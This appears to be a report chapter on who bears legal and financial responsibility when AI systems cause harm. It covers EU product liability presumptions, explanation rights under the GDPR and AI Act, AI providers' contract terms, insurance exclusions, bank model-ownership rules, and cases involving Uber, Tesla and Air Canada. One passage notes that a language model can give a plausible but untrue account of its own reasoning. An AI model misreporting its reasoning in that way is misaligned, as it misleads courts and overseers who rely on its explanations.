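A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order is limited to what is necessary and proportionate. Trade secrets are not necessarily a reason to refuse disclosure, because the court can protect them, for example by limiting who may attend the hearing or read the documents. The company can also ask for the claimant's evidence.

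The court may order the company to present its evidence in a form that is easy to understand. The recitals of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* add that a company may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. A company could therefore have to turn a million lines of logs into a readable timeline. It is less clear that a judge could order it to run SHAP on a model for the first time, since that would produce a new analysis rather than organize existing evidence. National procedures will also differ. Reed Smith reports that some countries are writing new disclosure rules while others rely partly or wholly on existing ones.

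The court presumes that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered. It also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, for example by lacking a logging function that the law requires. The same presumption applies if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, as when a glass bottle explodes. If a defect is proven and the damage is of the kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

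A further presumption, the most important for machine learning, applies when a claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link even after disclosure, particularly because the case is technically complex. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely. The sources of complexity listed in the recitals include machine learning and causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that the difficulties exist, but does not have to prove them or explain which features of the system cause them.

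The presumption does not reverse the burden of proof, which the recitals expressly aim to avoid, so a claimant with only a suspicion still loses. How much it helps will depend on the country. German judges normally have to be firmly convinced of a fact, so a claimant there gains a good deal by having to show only that it is likely. In Ireland, the usual civil standard is already "more likely than not", so the gain may be small. Reed Smith also notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the rule that national laws must be neither stricter nor more lenient than the directive.

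### An insulin overdose, with and without records

Suppose the insulin app first goes on sale in Germany in January 2027. A man with type 1 diabetes eats 50 grams of carbohydrate, for which he normally takes 5 units of insulin. The app recommends 11 units, and he injects them. His blood sugar falls dangerously low, he has a seizure, and he breaks his wrist as he collapses. He sues the app's developer. He has the hospital's notes, a screenshot of the recommendation and a diary of his earlier doses. This evidence should be enough to make his claim plausible.

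In one version of the case, the developer keeps good records and discloses them. The log shows that the sensor sent a glucose reading of 18 millimoles per litre with a fault warning, and that the app used the reading anyway. The man's blood sugar was actually about 6. The app also stored a SHAP explanation, which attributes a large part of the recommended dose to the glucose reading. An expert reruns the same version of the model with a reading of 6 and gets a recommended dose of 5 units.

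The man must prove the defect to the ordinary German standard, because he can hardly claim excessive difficulties when the records are this clear. The log is his main evidence of the defect, since people are entitled to expect a medical app to reject a reading that arrives with a fault warning. The SHAP chart directs the expert to the glucose reading, and the rerun shows what difference the reading made. Dangerously low blood sugar is a typical result of too much insulin, so the court presumes the causal link. The developer can still try to show that something else caused the seizure, or that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The second defence cannot succeed here, because the sensor had reported the fault.

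In the other version, the app saved only the recommended dose. The developer has since retrained the model and deleted the old one, so nobody can rerun it. The man cannot tell whether the app used a bad sensor reading, misestimated his meal or had a poor model.

If the developer had the logs and withheld them, the court would presume a defect. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the developer has, so it doesn't apply to logs that were never kept. This seems to reward bad record-keeping. The presumption against products that lack a legally required logging function partly addresses this problem. The EU's AI Act, its main law on AI systems, will require high-risk systems to keep logs, and AI in medical devices that need outside certification is high-risk. But this duty starts only in August 2028 for AI that forms part of a regulated product. In January 2027 the man would need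 to find a logging requirement elsewhere, for example in the rules on medical devices.

A recommendation of 11 units is not an obvious malfunction either, since some people need that much with dinner. The man therefore has to rely on excessive difficulties. He argues that he cannot examine a deleted machine learning model, and offers evidence that a defect is likely. His diary shows that he has taken about 5 units with similar meals for years. Suppose eight other users of the same sensor have also reported sudden high recommendations. If this evidence persuades the judge, the developer must disprove the defect without the model it deleted, which was the best evidence for doing so.

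| What the court must settle | The developer kept usable records | The developer kept only the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Was he injured? | The man proves it from hospital notes | The man proves it from hospital notes |
| Was the app defective? | The man proves it to the ordinary standard, using the log and the rerun | The man shows that it is likely, and the developer must then disprove it |
| Did the defect cause the injury? | The court presumes so, because the injury is typical, and the developer may disprove it | The court presumes so if the man shows that it is likely, and the developer may disprove it |

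The man probably wins with the records. Without them, he has to prove less, but he also has less evidence. If he had no diary and no other users had complained, he might lose, and the developer would have benefited from keeping no records.

### Claims against deployers

The man could also sue his hospital if it had ignored complaints about the app. The directive's presumptions would not help him against a hospital that had only used the product, so he would have to prove carelessness under national law.

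The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for such cases in 2022. According to a Council of the EU text on the product rules, the proposal would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims for damage caused by AI systems. In some cases, judges would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. The proposal was not limited to the product directive's list of harms, so it might also have helped people with discrimination claims under national law. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

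Some members of the European Parliament want the withdrawn AI liability rules back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports on a debate in October in which a leading Socialist called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. But the AI Act mainly lets regulators order changes and impose fines, and does not give an injured person a claim for compensation.

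The debate is partly about harm caused before a company sells anything. According to Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), recent incidents involving AI agents raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. Under the new product rules, a manufacturer has a defence if it proves that it had not put the product on the market or into service. Someone harmed by a developer's internal experiment may therefore have recourse only to national negligence law. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a new liability act that covers testing and development.

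### Legal duties to explain a decision

The refused loan applicant has little chance of compensation under the product rules, but other laws entitle her to an explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what that phrase requires (*Dun and Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22).

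A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found the customer's credit standing too low. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

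That is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. A SHAP chart could also form part of a lawful answer, but unless the cut-off is also explained, the applicant might not understand why a score of 34% led to a refusal. LIME is harder to defend because its weights come from a simpler stand-in model, and the court asked for the principles the company actually applied.

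A company that pleads trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests. An Austrian law that generally denied access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The lender has to answer the applicant even if the developer would rather keep the information secret.

The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In the loan case an officer clicked "decline", but the right may still apply. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held in 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The applicant would therefore still have the right if the officer almost always followed the score.

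Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation when a deployer relies on the output of certain high-risk systems for a decision that significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a human plays a real part in the decision, but only where EU law does not already provide such a right. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk.

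Article 86 is law, but its start date is uncertain. Most of the high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of them, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But Section 1 of Chapter III contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no credit model counts as high-risk, and nobody can use Article 86, until December 2027. The applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR for now.

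The United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days, and either state the specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without saying whether hers was too long or too short.

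For scoring systems, the official commentary accepts reasons chosen by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with an average. The average may be that of all applicants or of those who only just passed, and the choice can change which factors appear in the letter. SHAP has the same weakness because its values also depend on the comparison group.

If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the bureau that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute the three late payments, and the bureau generally has 30 days to investigate. This helps her more than a precise account of the model would. But she still has to notice the mistake and complain, even though the bureau made it.

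### Blaming the machine under American law

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It bars them from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule resembles Nissenbaum's view that computers should not serve as scapegoats.

The law has a modest effect because it does not make anyone liable. The claimant must still prove negligence, a defective product or another ground for liability. Defendants may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer can no longer tell a Californian jury that the model acted on its own, but it can say that no reasonable company would have predicted what the model did. The two arguments may sound much the same to the jury, but the claimant can answer the second with evidence about what the developer knew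 or could have found out.

No comparable federal law exists. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, described three major proposals, none of which had become law. The SAFE AI Act would change liability most directly, by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the final wording imposed liability without fault, an injured person would no longer have to show that the developer could have foreseen the action. The other two, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, focus on evaluating and controlling advanced models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

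Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a broader, bipartisan push by senators to make both the makers and the users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when somebody misuses them. Criminal liability could extend to individual employees much more readily than claims for compensation do, but this too remains a proposal.

### Explanations as evidence for each side

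A company can use an explanation to rebut a presumption of defect. Suppose the insulin app's log shows that the glucose reading was correct but the man entered his dinner twice. The SHAP explanation attributes the high dose to carbohydrate, and when an expert removes the duplicate entry, the model recommends 5 units. The developer can then argue that the app worked properly and that the man caused his own overdose.

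He could reasonably reply that people who log meals every day will sometimes log one twice. Under the directive, a manufacturer must allow for reasonably foreseeable use, which according to the recitals includes mistakes from a lack of concentration. A safe app might have asked him to confirm a second, identical dinner logged within a minute of the first. The explanation would correctly identify the cause of the dose, but the judge would still have to decide whether the design was good enough. The explanation could still reduce his compensation if the judge found him partly at fault.

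The person who prepared an explanation may have an interest in the result. A developer's expert can choose one comparison group for SHAP, and the claimant's expert can choose another and get different contributions for the same inputs. Rerunning the original model with one input changed is stronger evidence, because both sides can repeat it. Written reasons from a language model deserve the least weight. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that such a model can produce a plausible account of its reasoning that need not be true.

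Explanations can hurt a company by proving that it could have foreseen the harm. If the data scientist had run SHAP before the launch and reported that faulty readings were driving up doses, the man could show that the company knew of the danger. That report might decide a negligence case. Skipping the check would not protect the company, because cheap explanation tools lower $B$ in Learned Hand's formula.

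Under strict product liability the report matters less, because the developer is liable for a defective app whether or not it knew of the defect. The developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, but the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what its own staff knew. If a routine SHAP check would have found the problem, the defence fails. Finland does not allow the defence at all, according to Reed Smith.

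So a developer facing strict liability loses little by investigating its model, and may gain records it can use to rebut a presumption. The earlier worry that companies would avoid creating evidence of what they knew is more serious under negligence law, which applies to most claims against deployers. If a hospital receives a monthly report of the app's explanations and sees that the app is relying on faulty sensor readings, it can no longer say it was unaware. If the hospital had never asked for the report, the man would have to prove that it should have asked.

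An explanation can also affect the deadline for suing. Under the directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to sue also generally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. If the developer sends the man a clear account of the sensor fault in March 2027, his three years probably start then. A vague message about "an unexpected recommendation" might give him more time to sue, but he would understand less about what had happened.

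## Contracts, insurance and company rules on who owns a risk

Liability law determines what an injured person can claim. Contracts between companies cannot remove that person's statutory rights, but contracts and insurance policies largely determine which company bears the cost. A company's internal rules may also name an employee who is accountable for the model.

### What AI providers promise their customers

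Anthropic and OpenAI publish their standard terms for business customers. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small lender or software company usually has to accept the published ones.

A warranty is a promise about a product that gives the customer a legal claim if the promise is false. In its services agreement of May 2025, OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, but it does not promise that the model's answers will be accurate. In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic warrants little more than that it is authorised to make the contract. Both companies disclaim the warranties that a court might otherwise read into a sale, such as fitness for a particular purpose.

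Both also make the customer responsible for checking the model's output. Anthropic's customers must decide whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it first. OpenAI's customers are "solely responsible" for all use of the outputs. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, customers choose what access and instructions to give an AI agent, must supervise it, and are responsible for what it does on their behalf.

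An indemnity is a promise to bear someone else's loss, usually from a third party's claim. If a copyright owner sues a customer for using Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, the provider will defend the customer and pay any damages, subject to exclusions. Neither company's standard terms offer this protection for claims over a wrongly refused loan or a wrong dose of insulin.

Customers give indemnities too. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer must cover claims against OpenAI related to any application the customer built with its services. Anthropic requires less of its customers, who must cover claims related to their inputs or to uses that break certain rules, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law. Even so, if a lender sent an applicant's credit file to the model, Anthropic could argue that the applicant's claim was related to an input.

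A liability cap sets the most that one party can recover from the other. Both companies set it at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and both generally exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, or to wilful misconduct. These exceptions remain in the version dated 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's terms list no such exceptions and expressly apply the cap to negligence and strict product liability, but only as far as the law allows. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with American customers, does not let a company cap damages for harm it causes wilfully.

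Neither company's liability cap applies to indemnities. This helps a customer sued by a copyright owner, because the provider's promise to pay is uncapped. But the customer's promise to cover claims about its own application is also uncapped, while its claim against OpenAI for a bad output is normally capped.

These terms are fairly typical, and in some ways better than average. In figures published through Stanford's CodeX centre in March 2025, the contract-rating company TermScout found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual-property claims, and only 17% promised that the product would match its documentation.

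Providers have a reasonable argument for caps on their liability. A company that sells the same model to thousands of businesses cannot know whether a customer will use it to draft birthday cards or to refuse loans, and it charges the same price either way. The customer knows what is at stake and can add checks. But the customer often cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, so it may be paying for errors that only the provider could have prevented.

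### A loss passed along the chain

Suppose the software company in the loan case sells its credit model on terms like Anthropic's, and the lender pays £60,000 a year for it. The credit bureau's practice of matching people by name and postcode affects hundreds of applicants, and the lender loses £800,000. Of this, £300,000 is profit it would have made on good loans, £400,000 is compensation to applicants, and £100,000 is the cost of rechecking old files.

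The contract excludes the lost profit, which leaves £500,000. Even if an arbitrator decides that the software company broke the contract and caused all of that loss, the cap reduces the award to £60,000. The software company then turns to the bureau, which sold it the payment records for £20,000 a year under a similar cap.

| Company | Pays or loses | Recovers | Left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | £800,000 | £60,000 | £740,000 |
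| Software company | £60,000 | £20,000 | £40,000 |
| Credit bureau | £20,000 | nothing | £20,000 |

The bureau made the original mistake and bears 2.5% of the loss. The lender bears 92.5%, mainly because the model cost little compared with the damage it could do. An English court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap on liability in standard terms, but judges are reluctant to do so when both parties are businesses.

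An explanation could change this result if it showed what the software company knew. Suppose the product manager had seen the SHAP result with the nine-year-old's debts and shipped the model anyway. The lender could argue that this was gross negligence. If the lender succeeded, neither the cap nor the exclusion of lost profits would apply under terms like OpenAI's, and the software company could owe the full £800,000. Without the SHAP result, gross negligence would be much harder to prove.

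The refused applicants did not sign any of these contracts, so they cannot use them to make anyone fix the problem. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between halting a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. A liability cap concerns only compensation. The lender has no contract with the bureau that would let it demand a better matching rule, and the bureau has little financial reason to write one if each customer can recover only a year's fees.

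Hopkins and colleagues argue that these chains grew out of many separate deals, which encouraged companies to assume that they had little responsibility. But companies could write the deals differently. The software company could require the bureau to report matching errors within a week, for example, and could promise to pass the reports on to lenders. Cen and colleagues argue that mapping the links between companies can show regulators where in the chain a rule would do the most good. In the loan case that is probably the bureau, since one better matching rule would help every lender that relies on its records.

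### Insurance exclusions

The lender may hope that its insurer will cover the remaining £740,000. Traditional liability policies often did not mention AI, and an insurer might have to pay for a loss caused by a model because nothing in the policy excluded it. The law firm Fenwick compares this with the history of cyber insurance. Ordinary policies used to cover some computer attacks without mentioning them, until insurers added exclusions and began selling separate cyber policies.

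In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, summarised in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel, from a company's general liability policy. A narrower version removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes coverage for bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers products a company has sold and work it has finished.

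The exclusions define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A chatbot that tells a man with diabetes to inject 11 units of insulin clearly fits this definition. It is less clear whether the random forest in the loan case does, because it outputs a score rather than text or images, but an insurer could call its score of 34% a response.

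The lender would probably not reach that argument, because general liability policies do not usually cover purely financial losses. It would claim instead on an errors-and-omissions policy, which covers mistakes in professional services. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for these policies. The exclusion removes cover for claims over the use or development of AI and over a company's own AI policies and procedures. If the lender's policy contained this exclusion, the lender would probably bear the £740,000 itself.

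Berkley offers the same exclusion for policies that protect directors and officers. If a policy has that exclusion and shareholders sue a senior manager over a badly controlled credit model, the manager might have to rely on the employer to pay for a defence.

Nobody yet knows how common these exclusions will become. Insurance Journal reported in July 2026 that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the standard wording, but the executive who helped write it did not know how many had adopted it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption, though she thought some insurers would charge higher premiums instead. Courts had not yet decided a leading case on what the exclusions mean. Insurers have reason to worry, since the broker Gallagher counted 137% more AI-related lawsuits in 2025 than in 2024.

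Companies that lose this cover can look for specialist policies. *ISO Makes AI Excludable*, from the newsletter insuranceintel, describes generative AI risks as moving into cyber insurance, errors-and-omissions policies for technology firms, and standalone AI policies. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, for legal claims over AI tools that perform worse than expected. It might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

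A policy of this kind depends more on measured accuracy than on explanations. It might not help the lender, because the bureau's mistakes were there from the start and the model may have been as accurate as the software company promised.

### Who owns a model inside a bank

Bank regulators have written unusually detailed guidance on who should answer for a model. The American guidance of 2011, SR 11-7, gave each model an owner with "ultimate accountability for model use and performance". OCC (2011), the version issued by the regulator of national banks, made business units generally responsible for the model risk from their strategies. A model's owner had to make sure that staff built and used it properly, that it was validated and approved, and that validators had the information they needed. Risk-control staff had authority to restrict a model's use.

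The 2011 guidance also told banks to track how often staff overrode a model and whether they were right to. If staff overrode it often, or their changes consistently improved the results, the model probably needed revision. This gives the loan officer some protection, because her bank should consider whether frequent overrides point to a problem with the model before treating them as disobedience.

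In 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which still recommends naming the people responsible but does not use the term "model owner" or list duties for the board of directors. The new guidance is not enforceable, but supervisors can still act if poor management of a bank's models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and announced that the regulators would ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

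The guidance no longer describes the model owner's job, but American banks may well keep the role, since they have spent 15 years building systems around it.

British guidance still does. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. It would not cover a small car-loan company, so suppose the lender is a large British bank. The roles might then look like this.

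| Role | In the loan case | Answers for | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Head of consumer credit | The model's development, use and performance | An accurate entry in the bank's list of models, including purpose, assumptions and limitations |
| Developer | The software company's data scientist | Research, design and testing | Data sources and their quality, method, test results and known limitations |
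| User | Loan officer | Using the model for its intended purpose and allowing for known limitations | The identity of each user |
| Independent validator | A separate team in the bank's risk department | An impartial opinion on whether the model suits its use | Findings, unfinished repairs, and who reviewed the model and when |

The owner may also be the developer or a user. The validator must be independent of both and have no stake in whether the bank approves the model. The bank must also name a senior manager with overall responsibility for how it manages model risk.

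The developer's documentation should be detailed enough for an outside expert to understand how the model works and reproduce its results. Documentation this detailed would cover some decisions that a SHAP chart leaves out, such as which data the software company bought and how it defined default.

The software company's data scientist does not work for the bank, so the bank's internal rules do not automatically bind her. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects the bank to check that models it buys have been validated to the bank's own standards and that the vendor's data is relevant. The data in the loan case came mostly from credit-card customers, so the bank should have assessed how much this mattered for car loans and told the model's owner and users about any limitations. The loan officer, who knew nothing about where the score came from, could fairly complain that nobody told her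 about them.

All of this is evidence of the duties regulators want banks to assign, which may differ from what bank staff do. A bank can name an owner for every model even if some owners have never opened a validation report. Interviews with staff are better evidence of whether an owner has any real control.

### Who has to explain a decision

*Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, assigns a different set of duties. The product manager decides what kinds of explanation the system must provide and considers how its use could affect people. The development team builds a system that can produce those explanations, preferably with interpretable methods. The "implementer", in this case the loan officer, weighs the explanation against other evidence before making a decision. Compliance staff may have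 to explain the decision again if the applicant complains. Senior management has overall responsibility for ensuring the system is explainable enough.

The ICO recognises that one person may hold several of these roles in a small organisation. It suggests that senior managers and compliance staff ask the product manager for assurances that the explanations are good enough. That gives the product manager a clear duty, but it could let senior managers rely on those assurances without looking at the explanations themselves.

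An organisation that buys an AI system still has the primary responsibility for explaining decisions to the people they affect. If the system does not provide explanations, the buyer may need a second model to produce them. A lender therefore cannot tell a refused applicant to ask the software company. It could try to pass some of this work to the company by contract, for example by requiring a SHAP chart and a plain-language summary with every score, but it would still have to answer the applicant.

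### Whether an explanation can change the owner

None of these documents makes ownership of a model depend on whether anyone can explain it. The head of consumer credit owns the loan model with or without a SHAP chart, and showing the chart to the loan officer does not transfer that ownership. The Prudential Regulation Authority lets banks count poor explainability towards a model's complexity rating, which can lead to more demanding validation. The Federal Reserve treats interpretability measures as one way to examine a model when its theory is impractical to evaluate. In both cases, staff obtain explanations while checking the model, normally before the bank starts to use it.

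An explanation can still give other people new responsibilities. Under the British guidance, users have to allow for a model's *known* limitations. Suppose a validator uses SHAP and discovers that late payments raise scores sharply even when the dates are impossible. The owner records that the model may be using other people's debts, and tells the loan officers. An officer who then refuses someone without checking the payment dates is failing in a duty she did not have before the warning. The owner keeps the same role and must still get the model fixed, but can now point to the warning that the officer ignored.

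OpenAI's indemnity for copyright claims over a model's output does not apply if the customer knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe, or if the customer ignored relevant citation or safety features. A citation tells the customer something about where an output came from, though it does not explain how the model works. If the citation links to an article that the output closely copies and the customer publishes the output anyway, the customer may have to pay the article's owner without OpenAI's help.

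## Court cases and incident records

Laws, contracts and company rules set out who should answer for a failure, while court files and accident reports record who did in a particular case. Five much-discussed disputes concern a self-driving test car, a Tesla on Autopilot, an airline's chatbot, a formula for rating teachers, and software that screens job applicants. Lawyers and investigators in these disputes relied heavily on logs, screenshots and recorded data, and hardly at all on post-hoc explanations such as those produced by SHAP.

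### Uber's test car in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency. Vasquez had been looking down until about a second before the impact.

The car kept a log of what its software detected. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the log to reconstruct the crash in a 2019 report.

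| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Kept changing the classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and ignored her earlier positions after each change |
| 1.2 | Registered that a collision was coming and began a one-second delay before acting |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow the car |

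Uber's engineers had added the delay because the software often reacted to hazards that weren't there. They had also designed the software without allowing for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and some months earlier it had cut the crew of each car from two operators to one.

Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through a revised version of the software, which started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber may not have been able to finish that version by March 2018, but the test shows that the sensors had supplied enough information to avoid the crash.

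The Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was that Vasquez, distracted by her phone, failed to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The Board does not decide who is liable, and federal law bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

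Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death, for an undisclosed sum. A year later, a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging the company with a crime. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, relying on video of her face and on records showing that her phone had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers replied that she was only listening to the show and had looked down at work messages. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

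Vasquez closely fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone. She could have prevented the death by watching the road, so it was reasonable to hold her partly responsible. But she did not design the delay or remove the second operator, and nobody faced charges for those decisions. The software log was the best evidence of Uber's mistakes, yet it had little effect on either legal outcome, since the family had settled long before the Board published its analysis.

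### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury divided the blame for an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, between the driver and the car's manufacturer, Tesla. George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

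Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla. They argued that the car was defective because it lacked geofencing that would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check that he was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which defends Tesla, lists these three features. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and so was overriding the car's speed control.

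In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It valued the harm at $129 million in total.

| | Total harm | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59.0 million | $19.5 million | $39.5 million |
| Angulo | $70.0 million | $23.1 million | $46.9 million |
| Both | $129.0 million | $42.6 million | $86.4 million |

Under Florida law, unlike the EU's product rules, each party generally pays only for its own share of the blame, so each percentage point cost Tesla $1.29 million in compensation. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, far more than its share of the compensation. The jury considered McGee twice as responsible as Tesla, but he had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to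 Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

The punitive award may shrink. Before the trial, the two sides agreed to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, but the Associated Press reported that they disagree about which compensatory figure to use. If it is Tesla's $42.6 million share, the limit is about $128 million and Tesla would owe about $170 million in all. If it is the full $129 million, the limit is $387 million and the punitive award would not change.

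The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video that the car had recorded just before the crash. According to the Associated Press, Tesla repeatedly denied having this evidence until a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs found it. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. The dispute can't have helped Tesla's credibility with the jurors, but jurors don't explain the amounts they award, so nobody can tell how much of the $200 million was due to it. If the plaintiffs had been unable to afford an expert, they might never have seen the recording.

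Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) page lists the appeal as pending.

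The Chamber of Commerce and its allies argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that automatic braking for objects outside the lane would have made cars brake for imaginary hazards. Uber's engineers had faced the same trade-off when they added their one-second delay. The argument is stronger against the braking feature than against geofencing, which would only have required Tesla to restrict where its own software worked. The Chamber also warns that companies will stop adding safety features if each one leads to demands for more. The verdict is too recent for anyone to have tested that prediction, which comes from groups that represent manufacturers and insurers.

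### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, customers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. This was wrong, because the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare and then applied for the discount, and Air Canada refused.

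Moffatt brought a claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024 the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

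The airline pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. A company that could have corrected its AI product's answers may therefore be unable to pass that job to customers by adding a link or a warning to check the answers.

Moffatt's screenshot of the conversation was enough to prove what the chatbot had said. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not need any. A detailed explanation of the error would have helped the airline only if it had also shown that staff had tested the chatbot properly. It is unclear whether the chatbot used machine learning.

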